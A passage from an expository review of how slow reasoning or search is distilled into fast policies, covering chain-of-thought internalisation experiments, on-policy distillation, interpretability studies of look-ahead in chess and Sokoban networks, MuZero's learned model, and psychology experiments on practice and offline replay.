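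The check is cruder than a tree search because it accepts or rejects a whole solution instead of comparing alternatives at each step. A solution with a useless step or two errors that cancel out therefore goes into the training set along with sound ones.

The loop also makes no progress on problems the model never solves. *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) points out that reinforcement learning on checked answers has the same limit. The researchers collected 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, failed to solve in 32 attempts each. Reinforcement learning on these problems left the model less likely to find a correct solution when given repeated attempts at problems from other tests.

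STaR's partial remedy is to show the model the correct answer and ask for a solution that leads to it. But a model given the answer may produce reasoning that is forced to fit it. Mendes and colleagues saw this when they had a model write solutions with an expert's solution in view. The model would ignore an awkward part of a result to reach the known answer.

### Taking the reasoning away

In 2024, Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a model on problems with every intermediate step written out, then removed the steps from the training examples one at a time until the model gave the answer directly. The method worked well for multiplication, which models fail to learn from questions and answers alone. The same year, Ping Yu and colleagues trained a model to give the final answers of several slow prompting methods without the text in between. This worked on some tasks and failed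 on others.

Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning through Internalization*, give the process a formal definition. A network with new weights θ′ has internalised a slow procedure if

h_θ′(x) = P(h_θ)(x) for every input x

and if it takes less time than the procedure on every input. Here h_θ(x) is the output of one pass through the network with its old weights θ, and P(h_θ)(x) is the answer that the slow procedure reaches by calling that network many times. For a chain of thought, P runs the network once per token and keeps only the last one.

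The definition requires the teacher and the student to be the same kind of network, as when a single brain changes with practice. The slow procedure also cannot alter the weights, since otherwise training itself would count as a slow procedure. The answers do not have to be correct, so a network that reproduces all the mistakes of its own reasoning has still internalised that reasoning.

Real networks rarely match a procedure on every input. A looser version of the definition requires only that the network have nearly the same average error as the procedure on a given range of inputs, which it could achieve while getting different questions wrong. AlphaGo Zero's training on its own search results also fits the framework.

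### Counting without writing the steps

Tsilivis and colleagues studied internalisation in small transformers that learned to count in a circle. A counter of order n has the states 0 to n − 1. At each step it adds the next input to its state and keeps the remainder after division by n. For example, a counter of order 7 that starts at 3 and receives the inputs 5, 6 and 2 moves to 1, then 0, then 2.

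| Stage of training | What the network learns to write |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 1, 0, 2 |
| First step removed | 0, 2 |
| All steps removed | 2 |

The table shows the left curriculum, which removes steps from the beginning. The researchers also tried removing them from the end and training on larger and larger leaps between states.

The main experiments used four-layer networks and ran the counters for 15, 20 or 25 steps. There were far too many possible sequences to memorise. Each network either learned the task or stayed near chance, so the team trained 30 networks per setting and counted how many exceeded 95% accuracy.

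Networks trained from the start on only the final state failed. Networks that wrote out every state succeeded, and the left curriculum often produced networks that answered correctly with no steps. In the last stage, these networks trained on the same kind of example as the networks that failed, but differed in what they had learned before.

### Why wide networks did better than deep ones

A network that no longer writes out its steps could still carry them out internally, one layer after another, or it could find a shortcut. In the example, the network can add all the numbers at once (3 + 5 + 6 + 2 = 16) and take the remainder after dividing by 7, which is 2, without representing the intermediate states 1 and 0.

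If the network carried out one step per layer, a network with about 25 layers should do best on a counter that runs for 25 steps. Tsilivis and colleagues tested this with a counter of order 7, keeping the total number of weights roughly constant while trading depth (more layers) for width (more units in each layer). Width helped more, and the 25-layer networks did poorly. In some cases a single layer was enough. The student probably reached its teacher's answers by a different method.

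Counters of prime order were the hardest to internalise. Orders 11 and 13 were harder than 14, 15 and 16, even in wider networks. Tsilivis and colleagues suspect that this is because some counters, unlike those of prime order, split into smaller ones. A counter of order 12 can run as two counters, of orders 4 and 3, because the two remainders together identify the remainder for 12. The team proved that a transformer can represent such a counter with a width that grows with the sum of the smaller orders, here 4 + 3 = 7.

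That can't be the whole explanation. Sixteen is a power of a single prime, so it doesn't split under this formula either, but it was easier than 11 and 13. The theorem also establishes only that a compact solution exists, and training may not find it.

### A proof for hidden parity

Tsilivis and colleagues also proved that removing steps can teach a network a task that is very hard to learn directly. The input is a string of random bits, and the answer is 1 if a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. If the subset is bits 2, 5 and 9, a learner that has identified only bits 2 and 5 still predicts the answer no better than chance, because bit 9 reverses it half the time. Partial progress therefore brings no reward that could guide training.

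A chain of thought can split the task of finding the parity of bits 2, 5 and 9 into three steps, which give the value of bit 2, the parity of bits 2 and 5, and the answer. The network can learn the first step separately because it depends only on bit 2. When training removes that step, the network has to give the parity of bits 2 and 5 directly, but it already uses bit 2 and only needs to add bit 5. The next stage removes the second step, and the network adds bit 9 in the same way.

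With high probability, this procedure trains a simplified one-layer transformer to answer correctly on every possible input. The computation grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Direct learning is hard in the statistical query model, which researchers often use to describe the limits of gradient-based training.

The simplifications matter because the researchers built the test for odd and even sums into the network, so training only had to find which bits to add. Still, the result goes further than the Dyna experiments, which showed only that rehearsal speeds up learning. Here the slow method lets the learner reach a fast policy it would probably never find from answers alone. But in both the proof and the counter tasks, the researchers supplied the correct steps, whereas in expert iteration the program discovers them by its own search.

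### The loss on unfamiliar inputs

The internalised counters were less reliable when the inputs changed. Tsilivis and colleagues trained the networks on inputs that were all equally likely, then tested them on inputs biased so that their total was unusual. Networks that wrote out every state lost little or no accuracy. In the curriculum runs, accuracy on the biased inputs fell further as more of the written reasoning was removed, even where accuracy on familiar inputs stayed perfect. Adding layers helped with a counter of order 2 but not with counters of order 3 or 5.

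The likely reason is the shortcut of adding all the inputs at once. With a counter of order 3 and 25 random inputs, each 0, 1 or 2, the total averages 25 and usually lies between 17 and 33. A network that uses the shortcut learns the remainders for those totals, but its training may have included almost no examples with a total of 45. A network that writes its steps never has to add more than 2 + 2. This loss can't occur in the proof for parity, because the built-in test works for any total.

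The loss may be partly avoidable. The team also trained networks on a mixture of examples with long, short and no reasoning, each with a hint about the answer's length. These networks learned to answer directly, and they did better on unfamiliar inputs when allowed to write everything out. Networks from the curriculum did not show this improvement. Gradually removing the reasoning had also made them lose some of the slow method.

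### How far a single pass can look ahead

A network can also be taught to look ahead without written steps. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, tested what models discover without them. In their puzzle, several chains of equal length lead out from a central point. The model is given all the links as text, along with the far end of one chain, and must name the first point on the path from the center to that end. Each model trained on chains of a single length, and its only feedback was whether its answer was right.

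A small transformer learned to look three steps ahead, and the much larger GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to look five steps ahead. Models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing, but models trained on five steps could then handle up to eight. The networks could evidently carry out longer lookaheads than they could discover during training. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to write out the path backwards from the end learned to look twenty steps ahead after only 20 training updates.

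Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*, trained models to choose the next step of a proof without writing anything first. To make the task easier to learn, they started with short problems and gradually increased the number of steps the models had to look ahead. Qwen3-0.6B reached 98% accuracy on a mixture of problems that required up to 256 steps, compared with about 45% when it trained on the whole mixture from the start with the same amount of computation.

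The model stalled at 128 steps when the difficulty increased by 64 steps at a time, but it reached 256 with increases of 8. Progress also slowed with further training. For Pythia, a family of open models that differ mainly in size, the fitted curves level off at 51 steps for the model with 410 million weights, 82 for 1.4 billion and 235 for 2.8 billion. These limits are extrapolations.

Training on problems of increasing difficulty can therefore partly replace a written chain of reasoning. The parity proof depends on a similar progression, in which each stage adds one bit to what the network has already learned. Deep lookahead in a fast policy is not by itself evidence that a slow reasoner taught it.

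### How much leading models lose without writing

Many current models let the user switch off their long "thinking" text, but this doesn't always remove the written reasoning. *HyperThink* (2026) notes that a model in non-thinking mode can still write a step-by-step solution in its answer. *Thinking Inertia: LLMs Keep Thinking When Told Not To* (2026) tests six models for this behavior. Comparing the two modes may therefore understate how much worse a model would do if it wrote no steps.

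The puzzle with chains allows a stricter test because the model answers with only the first point. Xu and colleagues gave a March 2026 version of GPT-5.4 a few worked examples and set its reasoning effort to none. It did detectably better than guessing when it had to look up to seven steps ahead, which is far from solving the puzzle reliably. The twenty-step result with written reasoning came from other models with special training, so it suggests a large gap between answering with and without written reasoning but doesn't measure that gap for GPT-5.4.

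On ordinary questions, the effect of thinking before answering depends on the task. In *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, thinking raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on questions about what people mean or intend and by 20 points in two other categories, but lowered it in several others. *Benchmarking Chinese Commonsense Reasoning with a Multi-hop Reasoning Perspective* (2025) found that Qwen3 models recalled single facts about equally well with thinking on or off, but were much better at combining facts with it on. On tasks involving the individual characters of a text, *SyntaxBench* (2026) found that thinking made no difference for Gemma4-31B on four tasks it had nearly mastered, and that Qwen3.6-27B did better without thinking when given one worked example.

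Models thus need written steps most when they have to combine several pieces of information, and least for recall and for operations they have already mastered. We would expect this if training had moved the common short steps into the network and left the longer combinations to be worked out in writing. But the comparisons don't show how the models acquired their fast answers, which they may have learned directly from text.

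### Correcting the student on its own outputs

Like the chess networks that learned from a searching player's games, a language model that learns only from its teacher's solutions gets little practice in continuing from its own mistakes. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the solutions. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (Hong, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) describes a fixed teacher that computes its own next-token probabilities at every point in the student's text, and training that moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the student makes a mistake in the second line, it learns how the teacher would continue from there.

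A cheaper version scores only the token that the student actually wrote:

R = log [ teacher's probability / student's probability ]

If the student and teacher both give the token a probability of about 0.5, R is near 0 and training changes little. If the student gives it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, R is −2.3, and training makes the token less likely. The student gets feedback on every token, whereas the answer check in STaR gives one result per solution.

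Ko, Abdali and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Reasoning Efficiently via Relaxed On-Policy Distillation*, compared training methods on a model with 1.5 billion weights. Its average score on six mathematics tests was 44.4% before training. Reinforcement learning raised it to 47.8%, supervised fine-tuning to 51.5% and on-policy distillation to 54.4%. The teacher model used for distillation scored 72.5%.

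With a different teacher, which scored 64.5%, on-policy distillation lowered the student's average to 35.1%. Ko and colleagues trace such failures to a few extreme corrections. They estimate that on mathematics, the most negative 1% of scores made up about 96% of the total strength of the early updates. Training therefore suppressed many lines of reasoning that might have worked. When they limited these corrections and concentrated training on tokens where the student was uncertain, the student's average rose to 57.1% with the first teacher and 47.0% with the second.

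Hong and colleagues found that some larger teacher models with higher test scores transferred almost nothing to a student that improved a good deal under a smaller teacher. A weak student can also learn to copy the teacher's choice of words at each point while its whole solutions become incoherent, which leaves the teacher with nothing useful to correct. First training the student on the teacher's own solutions hardly raised accuracy by itself, but it made the later corrections much more effective.

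In self-distillation, the teacher and student are copies of the same model, but the teacher has extra information. Mendes and colleagues gave the teacher an expert's solution to each problem and trained the student, which saw only the problem. Experts write such solutions for human readers and leave out steps that the model needs, so training the model to copy them directly made it worse. For models that reason at length, they let the student propose each token and replaced it with the teacher's choice only when the teacher gave it too low a probability. The resulting solution stays close to what the student would write on its own.

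To discourage forced reasoning steps, the researchers also trained the student to differ from a third copy of the model, which saw only the main intermediate results and tended to jump from one to the next. With fewer than 1,000 expert solutions, the method raised the chance of solving a problem within 128 attempts by up to 31%. The trained models still wrote out their reasoning, but they matched the untrained models with half as many tokens. Because the extra knowledge came from human experts, the models were not learning from their own search.

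### A student that people can read

The fast policy can be an ordinary computer program instead of a neural network. In *Program Distillation*, Zheng, Ren and He (2026) had language models write programs for 27 control tasks, such as balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and making a simulated body walk. The language model reads the rules, revises a simple starting program, and receives the new version's results. The system keeps a revision only if it scores higher on a set of trial runs. The language model's weights never change, and the finished program runs without it.

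The starting programs averaged 0.204 on a scale from 0 to 1. The best finished programs, which Claude Opus 5 wrote, averaged 0.728, compared with 0.656 for networks trained by PPO, a standard method of reinforcement learning. The programs' lead was much larger in tasks with a fixed list of actions (0.864 to 0.733) than in tasks with continuous movements (0.633 to 0.603). The programs took 96 seconds to run the full set of tests on an ordinary processor, but they took 23 hours to write, while the PPO networks took about 5 hours to train.

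The comparison doesn't control for experience. The language model started each task with knowledge of physics and programming, while PPO started from scratch, used a single random seed and had at most a million steps per task. The comparison also doesn't show how well the language model would have done if it had chosen every action itself. Zheng and colleagues point out that a program can beat a more capable teacher when time is short, because a pole may fall before the teacher has chosen an action.

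When the student's policy is a program, a reader can see exactly what the student has learned. They can check which quantities the landing rule depends on, change one and predict the effect. But in the counter experiments, Tsilivis and colleagues had to infer their networks' method from which network shapes succeeded and which inputs made them fail.

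## What is found inside networks trained on the results of search

Researchers can read every number inside a neural network while it computes a move, and can change any of them to see whether the move changes. They have used this access to investigate whether a network that matches the search it was trained on has stored the answers or has learned to search within a single forward pass.

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with an example. White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. A network might choose the knight move because it has stored that answer for positions that look like this one. It might use a shortcut, calculating the right move from the present board without representing any later move, much as the small counting networks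 seem to have added all their inputs at once. Or it might look ahead, representing the rook's move to h4 and using it to choose the knight move.

### Probing and patching

A network's activations are the numbers that pass from layer to layer as it processes an input. A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some fact from these numbers. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score

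score(k) = w(k) · g

where g is the list of activations and w(k) a list of learned weights, and it predicts the answer with the highest score. If a probe can predict the rook move from activations that the network produces while choosing the knight move, those activations contain information about the rook move. The probe might also be working out the rook move by itself, so researchers train the same kind of probe on a network with random weights, or on the raw board, and compare the results.

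Even an accurate probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe detects. Suppose one unit is active exactly when the rook can reach h4, but no later unit receives its output. A probe could use that unit to predict perfectly whether the rook can reach h4, yet switching the unit off would leave the network's move unchanged.

Activation patching tests whether a network uses the information in an activation to choose its move. The researcher runs the network on the original position and on a corrupted copy, in which a small change has made the best move bad. She then reruns the original, replacing one activation with its value from the corrupted run. If the best move becomes less probable, the choice depended on information in that activation. The chess papers report the fall in log odds, log [p / (1 − p)], where p is the probability of the best move. A fall of 1 lowers a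 probability of 50% to 27%.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) points out that patching can miss information that a network spreads over several places. Even when patching shows that an activation matters, it doesn't show what later layers do with that activation.

### Look-ahead in Leela's network

Jenner and colleagues studied a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and 109 million weights, which was trained on searches run by an earlier version of the program. They ran the network without search, using one pass per position. Because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, they could look for signs of a future move in the activations for the square where that move would end.

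The puzzles came from a set of 900,000 on Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best line. A puzzle was kept only if Leela's network gave at least 50% probability to each of the player's moves and a much smaller network gave none of those moves more than 10%. The opponent's first reply also had to be easy to predict. This left 22,500 puzzles that were hard to solve by recognizing simple patterns.

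To corrupt a position, the team tried many small changes, such as removing a pawn or moving one piece. They chose one that hardly affected the smaller network's output but ruined the best move according to Leela's network. Crude pattern matching would probably miss such a change, but calculating consequences should detect it.

The papers count each side's turn as one move, so the "third move" is the player's second, here the rook's move to h4. In the layer where the effect was largest, patching the third move's destination square lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not directly involved in the corruption or in the player's first and third moves, the largest effect in each puzzle averaged only 0.55.

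The team also found one way the information reached the first move. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, which in this network are squares. One head often passed information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Setting the single number that controls this transfer to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

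Other heads connected squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. Jenner and colleagues stopped the heads for the piece making the third move from passing on information from the square where it would land. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles with longer lines. This suggests that the network computes some of what the piece would do after landing there.

A probe correctly predicted the square of the third move in 92% of puzzles, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. Together with the interventions, this is good evidence that the network looks ahead in these puzzles. But the selection favoured forced lines that the network already solved, particularly sacrifices. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply ended on the same square as the player's first move, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in the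 remaining puzzles. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position, and didn't test whether it compares different lines.

### How far the look-ahead extends

Cruz applied the same methods to longer lines of play in the same network. Probes could still detect the player's third and fourth moves (the fifth and seventh, counting both sides), although accuracy for the fourth was low and only somewhat better than for a network with random weights.

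He also selected 609 puzzles in which the network divided its probability about equally between two good first moves. Patching the square of the follow-up move in one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. This is some evidence that the network weighs alternatives, as a search does.

The result varied across other kinds of puzzle. The head that passed information from the third move to the first mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, and it mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate than in those that didn't. When all three moves ended on different squares, patching any single head had little effect. The opponent's moves played no significant direct role in any group, though probes could detect them. A conventional search has to consider the opponent's replies, so the network may rely on learned patterns of squares for some of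 its look-ahead. Cruz concludes that his methods can't determine whether the network is planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

### Correct moves that the last layer discards

A network can also compute the right move and then choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) examined which move Leela's network would choose if processing stopped after each layer. In many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move but the final output did not. Using nearly the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 such puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

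The look-ahead seemed to work normally in the failed puzzles. The same attention head mattered, and probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. Most of the correct moves began a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network chose a quiet move instead.

When Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, it gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average, so the search did not cause the network's mistakes. The positions had probably never occurred in training, which would mean the network never received the search's results for them as targets. It had learned a general preference for safe play, which usually helps. Moves read off just before the last layer gave a playing strength of 1,670 Elo, compared with 2,268 for the full network.

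To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the activations in a direction that made the network give less weight to the opponent's threats. The altered network solved 71.7% of the failed puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that the original had missed and failed 129 that the original had solved. It also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved, so the change did more than uncover answers the network had already computed. The change may have favoured aggressive moves in general, which would help on a test with many sacrifices.

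### Plans without a searching teacher

Leela's look-ahead may not be due to the searches that trained it, because similar evidence of look-ahead comes from networks that learned Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, without search. These networks learned through model-free reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for each step. They use a design that Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, which passes information through the same three layers three times before each action and so allows repeated computation.

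In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say an agent is planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. These probes did far better than probes on the raw board. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting, the predicted routes became more accurate.

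The team then designed levels with a short and a long route to the same end. They changed the activations so that the network represented the short route as one it would never take, and the start of the long route as its next direction. Changing the last layer made the agent take the long route in 98.8% of levels that tested its own path and 80.6% of levels that tested a box's path. Random changes of similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1% of levels, respectively.

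*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) tested such changes on difficult standard levels. The table gives each probe's F1 score (a measure of predictive accuracy on which 100 is perfect) and how often changing what the probe detected changed the network's action as intended.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Actions changed as intended |
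|---|---|---|
| Direction in which a box will move | 86.4 | 49.3% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will move | 72.3 | 7.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% |

The probe for the next box was fairly accurate, but changing what it detected almost never changed the network's action. Only the box directions were both easy to predict and clearly important to that action.

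A network can have a plan without having searched for it. Taufeeque and colleagues define search as generating several complete or partial plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. In 2024 they found no sign that the network they studied did this, though they had little confidence in that negative result. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) traced much of the computation in the weights.

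Certain groups of activations, which the paper calls path channels, mark the squares where a box or the agent will move in a given direction. On the first pass, the network marks a few squares next to the boxes and targets. On later passes, it extends these marks forward from the boxes and backward from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activity, which spreads back along a blocked route and erases it. If two routes remain, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives. When the researchers cut the connections behind this suppression, both routes stayed active.

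The network contains part of a model, because its weights encode which square a move leads to. It also chooses between competing routes, but it doesn't seem to calculate their lengths. A shorter route usually wins because its two ends meet sooner. To check that the path channels matter, the team erased what those channels had stored from earlier steps, and the solve rate dropped by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other channels lowered it by 10.5%.

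Finding planning inside a network therefore doesn't prove that the network learned from search. Leela's network might have learned to look ahead because doing so helps it play chess, whatever the source of its training targets. Jenner and colleagues compared it with a random network, but that comparison can't show whether training on search results caused the look-ahead. A better test would be to train two identical networks on the same positions, one on the results of search and the other only on the results of games, and check both for look-ahead.

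### Where MuZero's learned model is accurate

MuZero has an explicit model of its task, so researchers can measure directly how well it predicts consequences. The model doesn't have to predict what the screen will look like. Training compares its predictions with the rewards the program received, the visit shares from its searches, and estimates of value. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, tested the models of programs that had learned to balance a pole (Cart Pole), land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and play the video game Breakout. For a sequence of h actions, they measured the error

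| Σ γᵏ r(k) − Σ γᵏ u(k) |

where r(k) is the real reward at step k, u(k) the reward the model predicts, γ the discount factor, and both sums run over the h steps. Suppose the program earns 1 for each step that the pole stays up, and ignore discounting. If an unusual sequence of eight actions would drop the pole after three steps, but the model predicts that it stays up throughout, the error is 8 − 3 = 5.

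The models were accurate for short sequences under the program's usual policy. Errors grew with sequence length and were larger for sequences the program was unlikely to choose. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training also made large errors about the policies the program adopted later. A search that relies on such a model may fail to recognise a better policy even when it finds one.

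He and colleagues then tested how useful the models were for search. They replaced the value network with simulated random play, so that errors in the stored values could not affect the result. Without the policy network's move probabilities, search with the learned model worked to some degree in Cart Pole and failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. With those probabilities, search did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though it improved much less than search with the exact rules did. In Breakout, it did no better than the policy network alone.

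Hamrick and colleagues had traced similar failures of unguided search to poor value estimates. Later experiments by He and colleagues show that the learned model is a separate source of error. MuZero's model predicted consequences reliably mainly for actions that MuZero already tended to choose, so the policy network partly protects the search from the model's errors by favouring those actions. The experiments covered only three tasks, and methods that train a model to predict observations might generalise better.

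### Why the same move can come from different methods

Distillation can teach a network stored answers, a shortcut or limited look-ahead, and one network may use different methods in different positions. Even if the network's moves match the teacher's, that doesn't show which method it used.

Changing the position can rule out some explanations of the network's choice. Suppose another piece blocks the rook's way to h4. A network that has stored the knight sacrifice for boards that look like this one will probably still choose it, while one that looks ahead should not. But a shortcut that checks whether the rook's path is clear would also reject the sacrifice, without representing the rook's move. Researchers have to examine and alter the activity inside the network to distinguish this shortcut from look-ahead.

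## Behavioural experiments on practice and on revaluation during rest

Psychologists infer how a person decides from how long she takes and from what she chooses after circumstances change, because they can't read her stored answers the way researchers read a network's activations. Some experiments follow people as practice turns slow calculation into quick recall. Others test whether people change a choice after learning something new about where it leads, without practising the choice again.

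### From counting to remembering

In alphabet arithmetic, a person judges whether an equation such as A + 2 = C is true. Beginners usually count forward through the alphabet (B, C) and compare the result with the letter shown. Each extra letter they count typically adds 400 to 500 milliseconds to the response time. Children learn ordinary addition similarly, counting at first and later recalling the answers from memory.

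Logan (1988), in *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization*, trained adults on 80 such equations, half of them true. Each equation appeared 72 times over 12 sessions. Reaction times fell quickly at first and then more slowly, roughly following a power function,

RT = a + b N⁻ᶜ

where N is the number of presentations, a the time that would remain after unlimited practice, b the time that practice can remove, and c the rate of learning. For true equations that add 2, the fitted curve falls from 2.4 seconds on the first presentation to 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the last.

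Nearly all kinds of practice produce a curve like this, so the curve alone doesn't show that memory has replaced counting. Logan's theory makes a more specific prediction. Each time a person attends to a problem, she stores a separate memory trace of it, including the answer she reached. When the problem returns, all the traces race against the calculation, and whichever finishes first determines her response.

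Suppose the time needed to retrieve one trace follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 4 seconds. The fastest of two traces takes 2 seconds on average, the fastest of four takes 1 second, and the fastest of eight takes half a second. The standard deviation shrinks in the same proportion. The calculation time stays the same, so as traces accumulate, retrieval finishes before the calculation more often.

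The theory therefore predicts that the mean and standard deviation of reaction times will fall with the same exponent c. Logan found that curves with a shared exponent fitted his data about as well as curves with separate exponents. The same was true when people judged whether strings of letters were English words. In that task, people sped up much more on repeated strings than on new ones, so most of the gain came from remembering particular items.

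The equations that add 5 didn't fit, because people suddenly began to improve faster after about 24 presentations. Several said they had deliberately memorised these equations because they were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task himself, remembered A + 5 = F by thinking of the psychologist A. F. Sanders. Some of the fast answers therefore came from deliberate study as well as the steady build-up of traces.

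Timothy Rickard disputes the race between calculation and memory, arguing that people can carry out only one strategy at a time. In his experiments with invented arithmetic, people had switched completely to memory by about the 60th exposure to each problem. A power function described calculation and retrieval separately, but not the two mixed together. Delaney, Reder and colleagues (1998), in *The Strategy-Specific Nature of Improvement*, also conclude that the power law applies to each strategy separately. These researchers agree with Logan that memory takes over from calculation, but disagree with him about whether the calculation keeps running once people can retrieve the answer from memory.

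In alphabet arithmetic, deliberation directly produces the answers that memory later supplies. At first, a beginner counts to tell whether A + 2 = C is true. On Logan's theory, she then stores a trace containing the result of that count, so a counting mistake would be stored too. The answer comes from the calculation itself, whereas a win could reinforce the chess player's sacrifice without any calculation. A beginner could also learn the answers without counting, by memorising a printed list of true equations.

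Rickard found that learning was highly specific to the problems people had practised, whereas the chess networks could apply what they had learned to new positions. However, Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997) describe an experiment by Rabinowitz and Goldberg in which people who had practised a few questions such as D + 3 = ? could also answer quickly in the reverse direction. This suggests that they had stored a fact linking D, 3 and G rather than just a fixed response to each question.

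### Changing a choice without new practice

A retrospective revaluation experiment can show whether deliberation changes the value of an action, which alphabet arithmetic can't do because it has no later rewards. People learn an early choice, then learn something new about what follows it, and finally face the early choice again.

In the version in *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014), a person chooses between pictures A and B on a black screen. A leads to a green screen and B to a blue screen, and each of these offers two more pictures. The experiment has four phases.

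1. She makes 20 choices on the black screen and sees which coloured screen follows. There are no rewards yet.
2. She makes 20 more choices on the black screen alone. A pays 2 cents and B pays 1, so she comes to prefer A.
3. She makes 30 choices that start on the green or the blue screen. The best green picture pays 2 cents and the best blue picture pays 25. The black screen never appears.
4. She returns to the black screen and chooses between A and B ten times, without seeing what she earns.

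If both steps counted, A would earn 4 cents in total and B would earn 26. But in the last phase only the first step counts, so A is still the better choice.

A learner that relies on real experience alone has no reason to switch to B, because it has never chosen B and then received 25 cents. A planner has no reason to switch either, provided it knows that only one step counts. But a Dyna agent, which updates stored values from rehearsed steps, would mistakenly switch. If it rehearses the move from B to the blue screen during the third phase, B's stored value rises to 1 + 25 = 26, while A's rises only to 2 + 2 = 4. The agent can't subtract the part that no longer counts, because a stored value doesn't record how many steps it covers.

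### The effects of distraction and rest

Gershman and colleagues ran this design with students at the University of Texas. They had some students keep a running count of high-pitched tones while ignoring low-pitched ones, to hinder deliberation. The table shows how often each group chose B.

| Experiment | Group | Phase 2 | Phase 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tones in phase 3 | 11% | 41% |
| 1 | No tones | 12% | 56% |
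| 2 | Tones in phase 3, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | No tones, 30 trials | 12% | 53% |
| 2 | Tones in phase 3, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
| 2 | No tones, 50 trials | 11% | 45% |
| 3 | Tones in phase 3, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Tones in phase 3, then rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4A | Tones in phase 4 | 12% | 46% |
| 4A | No tones | 17% | 55% |
| 4B | Tones in phase 4 | 8% | 48% |
| 4B | No tones | 10% | 46% |

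Every group moved towards B. In the first experiment, with 119 students, those who counted tones during the third phase moved less, though the difference only just reached significance. Among the students who did not count tones, those with better working memory moved further (a correlation of 0.33). In the second experiment, 20 extra trials in the third phase removed the disadvantage of counting tones.

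The third experiment tested whether time alone would help. All 106 students counted tones in the third phase. Half then went straight to the final choices, while the others sat quietly for three minutes and listened to a piano piece by Prokofiev. The rest raised the shift towards B from 28 to 43 percentage points, although it supplied no new information about rewards. (The published test for this difference gives degrees of freedom that don't match 106 people, but correcting them would not change the conclusion.)

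In the fourth experiment, students counted tones during the final choices instead. If they were planning then, the counting should have interfered. It made no detectable difference among the 40 students in the first version or the 92 in the second. A Bayesian analysis favoured no effect over an effect by about 4 to 1 in the first version and 5 to 1 in the second.

Gershman and colleagues inferred from this pattern that a model-based system trains a model-free one between choices. Distraction during relearning reduces the opportunity for this training, while extra trials or a rest increase it. Distraction at the end has no effect because the stored values have already changed. A simulated Dyna agent reproduced the pattern when it rehearsed once after each trial in the distracted condition and twice in the other.

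The tones also made it harder to learn the rewards on the coloured screens. In the first experiment, distracted students chose the better picture there 70% of the time, compared with 84% for the others, so they may have changed their minds less often because they had learned less about the rewards. The third experiment counts against this explanation. Students who had no rest in that experiment chose the better picture 85% of the time, yet their preference for B rose much less than that of the undistracted students in the first experiment.

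Gershman and colleagues acknowledge that students may have planned in the final phase because they mistakenly believed that both steps still counted. The opening instructions had told them to consider what each first choice leads to. Such planning should take longer, but students whose choices shifted more were not reliably slower. The second version of the fourth experiment also told students that their rewards in the final phase didn't depend on second-stage choices, and they still chose B nearly half the time.

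### Brain activity during the rest

Knowing that a rest can help doesn't tell us what people do during it. In 2018, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues looked for reactivation in 24 people who played a thief searching buildings for money (*Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*). The first choice in each building led to one of two places, where a second choice led to the money.

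Participants each played four blocks, set in different cities. After learning a building, they started directly in the second-stage places and relearned the rewards there. In two blocks the rewards had changed so that the original first choice was no longer the best, while in the two control blocks the best choice stayed the same. Participants then made the first choice four more times without feedback. Switching their first choice was correct in the changed blocks, whereas it was an error in Gershman and colleagues' design.

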